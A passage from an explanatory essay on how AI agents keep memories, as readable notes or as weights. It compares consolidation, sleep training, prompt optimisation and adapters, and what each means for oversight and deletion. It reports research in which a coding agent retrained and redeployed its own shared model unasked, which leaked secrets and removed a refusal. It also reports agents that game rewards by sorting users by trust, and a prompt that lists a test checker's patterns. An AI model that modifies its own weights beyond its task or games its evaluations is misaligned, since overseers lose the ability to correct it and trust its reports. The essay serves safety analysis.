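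Two other studies also favour weights for abilities that have to carry over. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on one task against an adversary. Weight updates transferred better to later situations than learning from context did, and the agent forgot less. In *ParamMem*, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to produce reflections, which are comments that help an agent improve its next attempt. They report that this worked better than storing old reflections, and by a wider margin on types of question that were not in the training material. But they also report that another method based on trained weights did poorly on programming and multi-step questions, so putting experience into weights is not enough by itself.

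Most of these experiments used small models, which take less compute to train but may be unusually bad at learning from text. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) dropped part of a benchmark because models with 4 and 8 billion weights scored close to zero on the full version with every kind of memory. A larger model might learn more from the same notes. The company could test this by giving its agent customer complaints unlike any in its notes and checking whether months of note-taking had made it better at resolving them.

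### A model that has never seen linear algebra

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the most ambitious argument against relying on a store. He imagines training a language model on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting several linear algebra textbooks into its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, let alone develop the subject further.

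The argument depends on how a language model processes text. The text passes through a fixed stack of layers, and each trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token. Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed, at the current position or earlier in the text, so information can't move from a higher layer back to a lower one within a pass.

Linear algebra is a long chain of ideas, each building on earlier ones. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. To understand that sentence, a reader has to know what it means to multiply a vector by a matrix, and before that, what a matrix is. Suppose a model has 80 layers and needs ten of them to make sense of each new idea. It could follow a chain of eight ideas, so if a textbook's chain had thirty, the model would not understand the later chapters.

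After the model produces its first token, it starts again from its first layer with the same weights, so the textbook is as hard to understand as before. A student who doesn't know linear algebra can also start with a textbook and a notepad, but her brain changes as she works. After a few weeks, she can read a sentence that once meant nothing to her and use it to understand the next one. Byrnes thinks she learns through this change and that the notepad is optional. If she could send her notes back to the day she started, they wouldn't help her much, because she would still need weeks to learn the ideas in them.

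### Can the model write its way past the limit?

Alex Mallen replied that a model can reason across many forward passes. It can write down a conclusion reached in its top layers, and its bottom layers can process that text on the next pass. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can in principle carry out 80,000 steps in sequence. If it works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation, its early layers can form a detailed internal representation of the idea as it reads the explanation back. The model can then consult that representation whenever the word comes up again. Mallen argues that these stored activations do the same job as updated weights.

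Byrnes answered that the textbooks already explain clearly what a matrix is. Anything the model writes is more text in the context, and the model still has to make sense of all of it in one pass. On this view, no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that has never seen linear algebra, not even the notes of the mathematicians who invented the subject.

Writing creates a bottleneck. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the token carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the activations that produced it. When the model reads the text back, its early layers have to rebuild the idea from a string of tokens. The disagreement is about whether any string would let them do that quickly enough.

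Mallen thinks reinforcement learning could teach a model to write such strings. The model could learn to invent analogies suited to its own early layers, to try several explanations of the same idea, and to notice when an explanation isn't working and look for another. This might be slow and wasteful, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. After the exchange, Mallen still found this plausible, though a little less so than before.

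Another participant in the discussion asked what would happen if the first layer could read the final layer's output for the previous token. The weights would then need to contain only a method of learning, and the activations could hold the new ideas. That might overcome Byrnes's objection without any weight update. But people can't read activation memory, so the agent would lose the main advantage of a text store.

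### What the evidence shows so far

Byrnes supports the prediction with observations about existing models. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which would be odd if models could gain the same understanding from their context. Some people who do very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. When Byrnes wrote, mathematicians also seemed to agree that AI had not produced useful new concepts.

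That last observation is about the models of the time. AI has since advanced quickly in mathematics, so the observation is weak evidence of what current models can do.

Even if a model solved a famous open problem in an established field, that would not test the thought experiment, because the model would almost certainly have learned the field's basic concepts in training. Byrnes's prediction is about a model that has to learn a whole subject from its context and then build on it, so it could be true even if models can make great discoveries in subjects they already know.

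A model called talkie comes closer to a test. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it only on English text from before 1931. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. Matrices were known before 1931, so researchers can't use talkie to test linear algebra. But its training data contained no modern computer programs, and the programming language Python appeared about 60 years after the cutoff.

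The researchers showed talkie and similar models some Python functions and then asked them to write others. They counted a problem as solved if a model got it right at least once in 100 attempts. *Introducing talkie* describes one success. The researchers gave the model a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for the function that decodes the message. The model copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

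This required the model to infer that decoding reverses encoding, and to find the one symbol in an unfamiliar notation that controls the direction. The result counts against the idea that text from a completely unknown field is useless to a frozen model. But ciphers and subtraction were familiar in 1930, and the solution required only one small change. Byrnes's argument concerns long chains in which each new idea depends on the one before. A better test would give talkie a programming textbook and ask for a program that uses ideas from the last chapter, then compare the result with that of a copy trained on the same book.

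If Byrnes is right, a group of AI researchers with frozen weights could not develop an entirely new science, no matter how long they worked or how many notes they kept. Their developers would then have a strong reason to update the weights. Mallen doubts that AI research requires this depth of learning on the job, because models have already learned the relevant mathematics, statistics and computer science in training. Developers may therefore have less reason to abandon text stores for AI research than the thought experiment suggests. They have even less reason to do so at the mail-order company, because the agent's notes are about kettles, refunds and addresses, which any current model has already learned about.

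## What happens when stored memories are trained into the weights?

The mail-order company's agent can do its job with notes, but it reads them before thousands of conversations a day, and the company pays for the reading each time. To avoid this expense, the company may decide to train the model to act on the notes without looking them up, which is called consolidation into weights. People can't read a lesson in the weights as they could in the notes, so a company that chose a text store for safety can lose much of that safety later.

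### How a note becomes a habit

Suppose the company wants to consolidate the line "Customers give high ratings when I offer a refund before they ask." Its developers could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the memories.** The developers or the agent pick the notes to train in. This is partly guesswork because, as Anthropic points out, an agent has to judge what is worth remembering before it knows what it will face next.
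2. **Generate practice material.** Software writes hundreds of customer messages, such as "My kettle arrived two days late."
3. **Record what the model does with the note.** A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, reads the note and then each message. The software saves the probabilities it gives to possible replies.
4. **Train a copy without the note.** Another copy, the student, sees only the message. Training adjusts its weights until its probabilities match the teacher's.

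In symbols, training looks for new weights that minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x, m)\;\|\;p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over the practice messages *x*, where *m* is the note and *y* is a reply. Developers train a Cartridge by minimising much the same quantity, but there the weights stay frozen and the result can be detached.

The calculation is simple if there are only two possible replies, one that offers a refund and one that doesn't. Let *q* be the probability that the teacher offers a refund and *r* the probability that the student does. The mismatch is then

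$$q\ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r}$$

Suppose the model offers a refund in 60 per cent of conversations with the note and in 10 per cent without it. As training raises the student's rate, the mismatch falls:

| Student's refund rate without the note | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| 10% (before training) | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0 |

The mismatch reaches zero only when the student offers refunds without the note as often as the teacher does with it. The note *m* appears on the teacher's side of the formula but not on the student's. So if a manager later opens the file and deletes the line, nothing changes:

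| | Refund rate with the note in the file | Refund rate after someone deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Before consolidation | 60% | 10% |
| After consolidation | Unknown | 60% |

The training never shows the student the note, so it is unknown how often an agent that has the habit would offer refunds if it also read the note. It might offer even more than before. That gives the company a reason to delete the note once training is finished, but the note may be the only written record of the habit.

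### What gets lost on the way

A note in a file comes with information that the training objective doesn't preserve. Different steps lose different parts of it:

| Step | What is lost | In the company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing memories | Provenance | Training uses the lesson but not the conversations behind it |
| Generating practice material | Scope | Practice messages may include complaints for which the agent would never have retrieved the note |
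| Recording the teacher's replies | Expiry date | The teacher answers as of today |
| Training the student | Single-item deletion | Every lesson changes the same weights |

Training can make the agent apply a note too widely, which can be expensive. Suppose the agent offers refunds in 60 per cent of conversations when its search retrieves the refund note and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. If the search retrieves the note in one conversation out of five, the overall refund rate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10, or 20 per cent. But if the teacher is given the note before every practice message, the student learns to offer refunds in 60 per cent of all conversations. The company would then pay for three times as many refunds from the same note. Developers can prevent this by having the teacher use the agent's ordinary search, so that it gets the note only when the agent would have.

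Training a memory into the weights can easily lose its expiry date. For example, a note might tell the agent to send client 4471's parcels to her office until 31 December. In early December, the teacher reads the note and answers "to her office", so the student learns to give the same answer. In January, an agent with the file can see that the instruction has expired, but the student may keep sending parcels to the office. To teach the student the expiry date, developers would need practice messages dated before and after the deadline.

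Developers can preserve some provenance by logging which notes they train on each night. If refunds jump after a night with 300 notes, the log narrows the search to those 300 but doesn't show which of them caused the jump. If a single note caused it, developers could find it by retraining without half of the notes to see which half contains it, then splitting that half, and so on. That would take up to nine training runs. With a text store, they could run the same search by hiding notes from the agent, without retraining.

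These losses of provenance, scope and expiry are inferred from how the training works, and careful developers could avoid some of them. There is direct evidence that knowledge remains after its source is removed, because researchers have to check for this when they test consolidation.

### A model that sleeps

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes an elaborate form of consolidation developed at Google Research and Cornell University. The model has a wake phase, when it takes in new information, and a sleep phase, when it receives no outside input and trains on text it generates itself.

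The design builds on *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), which treats a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. Blocks of weights that change often hold recent information until later updates overwrite it, while blocks that change rarely hold information for longer. If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the model has to save the faster block's contents ten times before the slower one updates.

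Each time, the consolidation phase works like this:

1. The software calculates the faster block's next update but doesn't apply it yet, so the model still has its recent memories.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, similar to an adapter, to the slower block.
3. The current model becomes the teacher. The student is the model as it will be after the update, together with the new weights. Training changes only those new weights until the student responds like the teacher.
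4. The software applies the faster block's update and clears any small sets of weights that earlier sleeps had added to it.

The student trains partly on text it generated itself, with the teacher's probabilities as feedback. It also trains by completing passages the teacher wrote, and is rewarded for matching their meaning and wording. Its older weights stay frozen during this training, so new learning is less likely to corrupt what it learned earlier.

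In the second phase, called dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. The software mixes in randomly chosen parts of the network so that the material may connect new knowledge with unrelated subjects. The software then keeps the examples with the strongest training signal, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. The model receives a reward when a copy does better on the task. This extends SEAL, by Zweiger and colleagues, in which a model also writes its own training examples.

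Dreaming would make the refund habit even harder to trace to its origins, because the agent would rehearse it in invented customer conversations. Someone inspecting the training material might see hundreds of polite refund offers and no record of why the agent had started making them.

### What the sleep experiments measured

In one experiment, Behrouz and colleagues trained models on short passages, took the passages away, and asked questions about them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together:

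| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Full sleep | 48.9 | 46.2 |

The models learned almost nothing from fine-tuning without dreaming. Most of the improvement came from practice material the model had written. The lead over SEAL is small, and with 974 questions, some of it could be due to chance.

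This experiment is also relevant to deletion. With 200 passages, the full method's accuracy was 14.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, so it answered about 139 more questions correctly without a passage to consult. The researchers count this as a success, but if a company had deleted the passages at a customer's request, those extra correct answers would mean the deletion had failed.

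Another experiment tested whether learning to translate one language erased what a model had learned about another. It used Manchu and Kalamang, which were absent from the models' earlier training. A model given the material for each language in turn as ordinary context mostly fell back to its untrained level. A model with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning and Cartridges each did worse than plain context on at least one language. IT之家's *告别知识截止日* (2026), a Chinese news report on Google's work, describes the loss over successive languages as close to zero, but two languages is a short sequence compared with a year of nightly updates.

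The method also improved reasoning. On three mathematics competitions, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 5.4, 0.9 and 3.7 percentage points. On a set of abstract puzzles, it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, against 72.5 per cent for SEAL, though the test had only eight puzzles. On a separate benchmark that hid facts in very long texts, the model got almost perfect scores at lengths of up to 10 million tokens.

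Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, presents consolidation as a way for models to absorb new facts without catastrophic forgetting. None of the experiments in the main text measures whether people can find, correct or remove something the model has consolidated, or whether the model still refuses harmful requests after the sleep phase. The results support the claim that consolidation can work, but they don't establish how it affects safety.

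In this design, each sleep puts its lessons into a new set of weights, which developers could switch off to remove those lessons. This no longer works if a later sleep trains the lessons into a slower block and clears the original set, because they are then mixed with everything else the faster block held. Even before consolidation, nobody could read the lessons unless the company stored a separate copy as text, because the model keeps its recent memories in fast-changing weights or saved activations.

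Behrouz and colleagues model their method on the brain's transfer of memories from the hippocampus to the neocortex during sleep. Patients like H.M. often keep their older memories after damage to the hippocampus, but theories differ on how much those memories still depend on it. On the standard account, old memories eventually stop depending on the hippocampus. According to multiple trace theory, people always need it to recall an event in detail, and only general knowledge becomes independent of it. If that is right, people also retain what they learned more easily than the details of how they learned it.

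### Smaller, faster and more frequent updates

Sparse memory finetuning is another way to move experience into weights. It uses a model with a layer of memory slots, each a small group of weights. When new material arrives, training changes only the slots that respond to it most strongly. This causes less forgetting than training the whole model or an ordinary adapter. But the slots have no labels, and one that responds to client 4471's messages may respond to other clients' messages too, so clearing it wouldn't be the same as deleting a record.

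Doc-to-LoRA avoids a new round of training for each document by training a second network in advance. This network reads a document and produces an adapter for the main model in a single pass. The company could turn each client's file into an adapter and load it when that client writes. As long as it kept the adapters separate, it could delete one along with the file it came from. Clerks still couldn't read an adapter or correct one line of it.

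Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, already retrains a model after release by applying reinforcement learning to data from real users' coding sessions. It has released updates as often as every five hours. At that pace, it would release four newer versions before a day-long safety test of one version finished. Automated tests can run faster, but tests for slow changes in behaviour need time.

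Unlike consolidation, Cursor's training doesn't start from notes. What the model learns may never be written down for anyone to read, as with a refund habit learned directly from customer ratings.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* argues that it is good, for now, that most models don't learn from each conversation. If they did, malicious users could easily teach them racism, and even well-meaning users would probably make them forget their original training after enough updates. Cursor has updated a model frequently and still has a working product, but that doesn't show that the model's values stay the same. Users of a coding assistant also have less reason to test those values than users of a general chatbot.

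### Will companies consolidate their notes?

The most obvious reason to do so is cost. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, make the general point that a company pays to run a model every time someone uses it, but can spread the cost of training over the model's whole lifetime. Suppose the notes add *n* tokens to each request, the agent handles *c* requests a day, and consolidation takes as much computing as reading *T* tokens. Consolidation then pays for itself after

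$$\frac{T}{n\,c}\ \text{days}$$

A company whose agent reads 2,000 tokens of notes in each of 50,000 daily requests would save 100 million tokens a day by training the notes into the weights. If training costs as much as processing 500 million tokens, the company recovers that cost in five days. But if the notes change daily and it retrains every night, it spends the equivalent of 500 million tokens to save 100 million. Saving the model's activations for the notes would also make them cheaper to reuse, which would further reduce the benefit of training. The financial case is therefore strongest for lessons that rarely change and that the agent needs in nearly every conversation.

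Speed and skill are both reasons to train stored memories into the weights. An agent that has trained a lesson into its weights doesn't have to search for it, so it avoids both the delay and the risk of not finding it. Training may also be the only way to give a small model a skill that notes can't convey, as in the experiment with coloured grids.

The refund habit meets all of these conditions because it is general, doesn't go out of date, applies to most conversations, and raises ratings. Client 4471's address meets none of them, since it concerns one person and may change next month. A company that trained whichever memories saved the most money into the weights would therefore move its agent's habits there and leave harmless facts in a readable file, even though the habits most need a person's attention.

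There are also reasons to expect learning to stay in text. Companies that start with notes build tools to search them, share them among agents, and find out why an agent made a mistake. A method based on weights would have to be good enough to justify replacing those tools. Similarly, developers use written reasoning to monitor and debug models, so a less readable form of reasoning has to offer a larger improvement before they will switch.

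Notes are also easier to carry over to a new model than weight updates. A company that changes models has to repeat consolidation, which is easiest to do from the original notes, so it has a reason to keep them even after training them into the weights.

This weakens the argument from tools, because a company can keep its tools and still consolidate memories into the weights. Its clerks would then keep reading and editing a file that no longer fully controls the agent. They could delete the refund line and reasonably believe that they had fixed the problem. In that respect, a company with both could be worse off than one that had only the weights and knew it couldn't read them.

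### Can agents get the benefits without changing the weights?

An agent can reorganise its memories without training them into the model. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces a feature, also called dreaming, that changes only the memory store. On a schedule, it reviews an agent's past sessions and notes, looks for patterns such as repeated mistakes, and revises the notes. Developers can let it make changes automatically or approve them first. If it found the link between refunds and ratings, it would propose a sentence about it for the notes. Someone at the company could reject the sentence before it took effect or, if changes were automatic, find and delete it later.

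This kind of dreaming can uncover a lesson that would be missed in a single session. It doesn't make the agent better at using the lesson, which the agent still has to read every time.

Lee and colleagues address some of that weakness with a different kind of sleep, which works on saved activations. Each time the model has processed a certain amount of text, it pauses and goes over that text again to refine the keys and values it has saved. It then continues at normal speed. On unfamiliar program code, a model with one extra pass predicted the text as well as an ordinary model that had 2.1 times as much code to learn from. With three extra passes, it matched an ordinary model that had 2.39 times as much. In a test of a model with 1.2 billion weights, one extra pass slowed text generation by less than 3 per cent overall, and three slowed it by 8 per cent.

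The model keeps the full original text, and its weights don't change during sleep. If developers remove a note and discard the activations computed from it and from any later text, the note's influence through that session should also disappear. People couldn't read the refined activations directly, but they could still read the text used to compute them.

Developers have to build sleep into the model's original training, which multiplies the computing required by roughly the number of passes. The sleeping models also did slightly worse than ordinary ones at the start of a text, before they had slept. Lee and colleagues tested models with at most 1.2 billion weights, far smaller than those that run most commercial agents. Their result suggests that extra processing can replace some of what training would do, but it doesn't show that an agent could build up a new skill over months in this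 way.

### When an agent retrains its own model

An agent might change its model's weights even if the company using it has decided to keep everything in text. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments in which this happened. The experiments used an open-weights model, whose weights anyone can download and modify. One copy of the model ran a coding agent, another ran an application that the agent had to maintain, and both copies loaded from the same file.

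The application translated ordinary requests into commands in kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. At first it got none of the test requests right. The researchers told the coding agent that users were receiving wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their requests correctly. They didn't mention training. The agent had access to the application's code, tests, training tools and weights, and could deploy a new version.

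The agent concluded that the shared model was the problem, trained it, and replaced the old version with the new one. The application now ran on the new model, and the coding agent would too the next time it started, so an ordinary repair had in effect updated the agent's own weights.

Agents were more likely to suggest training when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was an obvious way to fix the application instead. Capable models suggested it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at it, though they completed the whole process less reliably. These conditions matter when judging the risk, because the researchers had put everything the agent needed within reach, and an engineer has good reason to consider training a model that has never seen a language. This problem can arise at a company that hosts its own model and lets agents maintain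 it, but not at one that rents a model over the internet without access to its weights.

Such training also had effects beyond the repair. In one demonstration, a retrained model absorbed sensitive information and later reproduced it without access to the original source. In another, self-modification removed a refusal that the model had learned earlier. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the shared model. The leak is direct evidence that deleting only the file is dangerous, because the secret can remain in the weights.

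The mail-order company could have the same problem if it gave a coding agent an ordinary instruction such as "improve our customer ratings". The coding agent might train the shared model on the highest-rated conversations and deploy it. Ratings would probably rise, but the agent that answers customers would offer more unrequested refunds, even though its notes file had not changed and nobody had decided to consolidate anything.

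Irregular recommends checking separately whether an agent may modify a model and whether the modified model is fit to use. An agent may have legitimate reasons to train a model and to release software, but the two permissions together can allow a change that nobody approved. A company could prevent this by making the weights read-only for its coding agents, so that a person would have to release each new version. That person would still need a way to find out what the new version had learned.

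## Can stores and weight updates be combined so that changes stay reversible?

A company that trains its agent's weights can return to an older version if it saved a copy, but it loses everything the agent has learned since. The mail-order company would rather remove the refund habit and keep what the agent has learned about faulty kettles. Several designs aim to make this possible, some by keeping part of the learning in text and others by making weight changes easy to discard and repeat.

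### Lessons written as instructions

Prompt optimisation improves an agent's standing instructions, or prompt, without changing its weights. In one method, GEPA, a language model reads the agent's attempts and their scores, explains what went wrong, and proposes a revised prompt. The software tests the revisions and keeps those that do best on one problem or another. Everything the agent learns this way is in the prompt, so a person can read it and undo a lesson by deleting a line.

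In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll tested whether prompt optimization also makes bad lessons visible. They applied GEPA in three settings with rewards that an agent could exploit. In one, simulated users asked about dubious ideas, and the agent received more reward for agreeing with those who had trusted AI advice before. The resulting prompt included instructions to check each user's history, debunk the idea for sceptics and confirm it for believers. Models that learned the same trick through reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their written reasoning that they sorted users by trust.

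Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the parts of each prompt that described the exploit. The agents exploited the reward less and kept their legitimate improvements. In a few cases, though, leftover lines led the agent to the exploit indirectly. A prompt may also omit a bad habit that the model had from the start, because the model needs no instruction to continue it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore recommends testing an agent's behaviour after inspecting its prompt.

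In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Since the rewards were exploitable, some of that gap may come from exploitation that nobody would want. Other results are mixed. *GEPA* (Agrawal and colleagues) reports that its prompt optimiser beat a common reinforcement-learning method by an average of 6 percentage points over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. But *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on predicting the output of programs, and the best prompt raised its accuracy from 22.8 to 30.2 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 41.4. Training ran for hundreds of steps with 256 attempts in each, so weight training may do better than prompting once it has enough attempts to learn from.

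Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by showing GEPA examples from a model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning. The mail-order company could use this method to avoid training the weights of its released agent. It would train a copy of the model on customer ratings, have GEPA write instructions describing what the copy does, and then discard the copy. If the instructions included "offer a refund before the customer asks", a manager could delete that line. Anything the instructions left out would be lost, including any useful skill.

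Prompts also get long. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a coding agent's prompt from 5 lines to 103 in one phase and to 195 in the next, close to the 200-line limit Anthropic advises for Claude Code's instruction files. Many of the new lines applied to a single test task and gave exact file paths and error messages. One lesson listed the output patterns that the task's automatic checker looked for. A reader can spot and remove such lines, but until then the agent reads them during every unrelated task.

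### Fast-slow training

Fast-slow training changes the prompt and the weights together. Tiwari and colleagues call the prompt the fast part because it can change after a few attempts, and the weights the slow part. Training repeats a cycle:

1. GEPA revises a set of four or eight prompts, using the current model's attempts.
2. Reinforcement learning updates the weights six times while the prompts stay fixed. The model attempts each problem equally often with each prompt, and training favours whatever did best across all of them.
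3. The next cycle starts from the updated model and the latest prompts.

Both steps try to increase the same average reward:

$$\max_{\theta,\,\Phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big], \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \phi), \quad \phi \in \Phi$$

Here θ is the weights, Φ is the set of prompts, and *r* is the reward when the model answers problem *x* with *y*. The aim is to store task-specific lessons in the prompts, so that the weights have less to learn and therefore change less.

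Tiwari and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning alone on three tasks, mostly using Qwen3-8B. The ceilings in the table are estimates of where accuracy would level off, from curves fitted to the results:

| Task | Steps to match the best result of weight training alone | Total attempts needed | Ceiling, weights alone | Ceiling, fast-slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's output | 3 times fewer | 51% fewer | 43.0% | 47.4% |
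| Mathematics | 1.4 times fewer | 16% fewer | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Checking claims against several sources | 3 times fewer | 51% fewer | 17.3% | 25.0% |

Each step takes longer because GEPA needs its own attempts. On the program task, a step took 329 seconds instead of 163. But matching weight training took only a third as many steps, so the total time still fell by about a third.

Fast-slow training also kept the weights closer to the original model. Tiwari and colleagues measured the distance as KL divergence, the mismatch between two models' predictions, which developers also minimise when they train a note into the weights. At equal reward, fast-slow training reduced the divergence by up to 70 per cent, but it brought no reduction in mathematics, where the starting model was worse at following instructions and so gained less from prompts.

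A model whose weights have changed less can learn more later. When a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning was then trained on claim-checking, its performance fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. The model with fast-slow training learned claim-checking almost as well as a model with no earlier training.

Divergence is an average, so it can be small even when behaviour changes a lot in a few cases. If the mail-order agent's refund rate rises from 10 to 60 per cent in one conversation out of fifty and stays the same in the rest, the average divergence is about 0.015. A rise from 10 to 15.5 per cent in every conversation gives almost the same average. Tiwari and colleagues also measured divergence on problems from the task they were training, and did not report whether the models still refused harmful requests.

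### What remains after someone deletes the prompt?

The prompts from fast-slow training are readable, and deleting them costs nothing. However, part of what the agent has learned is in the weights. For the claim-checking task, Tiwari and colleagues tested different combinations of weights and prompts:

| Weights | Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-slow | The one that developed alongside them | 21.2% |
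| Fast-slow | One optimised for the original model | 17.9% |
| Fast-slow | Original | 11.6% |
| Original | The one from fast-slow training | 10.6% |

With its original weights and prompt, the model scored below 3 per cent in related tests. Deleting the learned prompt would therefore remove only about half of the improvement. On mathematics it would remove very little, because almost all of the improvement there came from the weights.

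The second row shows that the weights and the prompt had adapted to each other, which seems to be the source of the method's advantage. When Tiwari and colleagues optimised a prompt once, froze it and then trained the weights, the result was no better than weight training alone. To undo a cycle cleanly, developers would therefore have to restore the earlier weights together with the prompts used with them. Deleting only the line about refunds would leave weights that had trained for weeks with that line in the prompt.

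The training also doesn't steer safety-relevant lessons into the text. The refund habit raises ratings wherever it is stored, so it could end up in the readable part or the unreadable one.

### Adapters that developers can unplug

Developers can also put each group of lessons into its own adapter. The company might have one for returns and another for delivery problems, or a new one each month. A side memory works similarly, holding corrections in extra weights next to the model's own. Developers could then remove a whole group of lessons at once, but they still couldn't read it. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, these designs reduce forgetting but introduce routing failures, conflicts between merged parts, and slow drift.

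Routing is the choice of which adapter to use. If a customer writes that her kettle arrived late and broken, the software may load only the delivery adapter, leaving the agent without what it learned about returns. This is like failing to retrieve the right note, but it is harder to diagnose because a clerk can't read the missing adapter to see what the agent should have known.

Loading both adapters can also go wrong. Suppose each one, trained separately, raises the rate of unrequested refunds from 10 to 60 per cent. In odds, that is a rise from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 2, or a factor of 13.5. If the two effects simply multiply, the odds with both attached are

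$$\frac{1}{9} \times 13.5 \times 13.5 = 20.25$$

which is a refund rate of 95 per cent. Tests of each adapter alone would not have revealed this. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten adapters can be attached or detached in 1,024 ways.

Unplugging an adapter works properly only if developers trained the other adapters without it. Suppose the agent offers refunds in 60 per cent of conversations with the first adapter, and the company trains a second on top of it that brings the rate back to 10 per cent. The second adapter has learned to divide the odds of an offer by 13.5. If someone then unplugs the first, the odds fall to 1 to 121.5, and the agent offers refunds in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations, far below the tested model's 10 per cent.

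### Rebuilding from the log

The company can avoid stacking by training one fresh adapter at regular intervals, always from the model it originally tested. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that systems with several kinds of memory still lack a settled rule for which copy is authoritative when they disagree. In this design, the text log is authoritative, and the adapter is trained from it and can be discarded. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, rate this kind of text memory strongest for provenance, permissions and deletion records.

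The company would work as follows:

1. New lessons go into the log as text, and the agent looks them up when it needs them.
2. Every four weeks, developers take the tested model and train a new adapter on every record in the log that is still valid.
3. If the new adapter passes its tests, it replaces the old one, which the developers delete.

Suppose a company updates its model every week, each time starting from the previous week's weights. Client 4471's address entered the log in week 10, and at the end of week 50 she asks the company to delete it. The company can't just subtract the week 10 update, because 40 later updates built on it. To remove the address reliably, it has to restore the weights from week 9 and repeat the 41 updates since then in order, without the address.

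| | Chain of weekly updates | Rebuilding every four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Copy saved after week 9 | Originally tested model |
| Records in the next training run | 40,999 | 51,999 |
| Extra training because of her request | 40,999 records | None |
| When the new version can be ready | After 41 repeated updates | After the rebuild in week 52 |

The rebuild uses more records, but the company would have run it anyway. If two weeks is too long to wait, the company can detach the current adapter at once and let the agent work from the remaining notes. The agent will be slower and may lack some skills, but if the company has also removed her address from the log and any notes based on it, nothing the agent still uses will contain the address.

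The rebuilds require more routine training. In a year, the weekly chain trains on 52,000 records. The thirteen rebuilds train on 4,000, then 8,000, and so on up to 52,000, for a total of 364,000, or seven times as many. If deletions are frequent, however, the chain can require more training than the rebuilds. Suppose the company handles deletion requests every four weeks and at least one always concerns a record from the first week. The chain then has to start again each time, which brings its total for the year to 52,000 + 364,000, or 416,000 records. Splitting the data among separate models, as SISA does, would reduce the retraining but make the agent more expensive to run.

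Rebuilding also removes instructions that have expired. For example, January's training material would not include the instruction to send parcels to client 4471's office until 31 December.

But a fresh adapter can relearn an old habit from the log. If the agent made 600 unrequested refunds in November, the next rebuild could learn the habit from the logged conversations even after a manager had deleted the written lesson. The developers would have to train only on approved lessons or filter the conversations as well. They would also have to generate practice answers with the tested model and the current log, because answers from last month's agent would pass on its habits.

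Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model learns from its own attempts, which depend on its weights at the time. The company could store those attempts, but a rebuilt model would behave differently and need new ones. Even with ordinary training, every rebuild produces a slightly different agent that has to pass its tests again.

### Approval before and after training

An approval gate holds each update until a person or an automated test accepts it. This works only if updates are separate events, so that a test result stays valid until the next update, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. An agent that changed its weights during every conversation would leave no time for such a check.

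With a rebuild every four weeks, the company could have two checks. Before training, a manager reads the proposed lessons and strikes out the one about refunds. If the month produced 300 lessons and each takes 20 seconds to judge, the review takes 100 minutes. The manager may start approving lessons without reading them, as people tend to do when they are often asked to confirm things.

The second gate tests behaviour after training, because lessons that are acceptable individually can together produce unacceptable behaviour. The company has to choose which earlier version to use as the baseline. Suppose the gate allows the refusal rate for harmful requests to fall by up to one percentage point from the previous version. Twelve updates could each pass and together lower the rate from 99 to 87 per cent. If the baseline were the originally tested agent, the gate would limit the total fall to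 one point.

*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to self-driving software, follows this rule. It compares each version with the first one deployed and counts the cases that got worse, which an improved average can hide. It also reports the worst stage in a series of updates and repeats the training with different random choices to separate the effect of update order from chance. The company could apply the same four checks to refunds and refusals.

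### Testing where an agent could end up

A gate tests one version of an agent at a time, but an agent that keeps notes also changes between gates, and each copy may have different experiences. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing the paths a learning agent can take, before release and during use.

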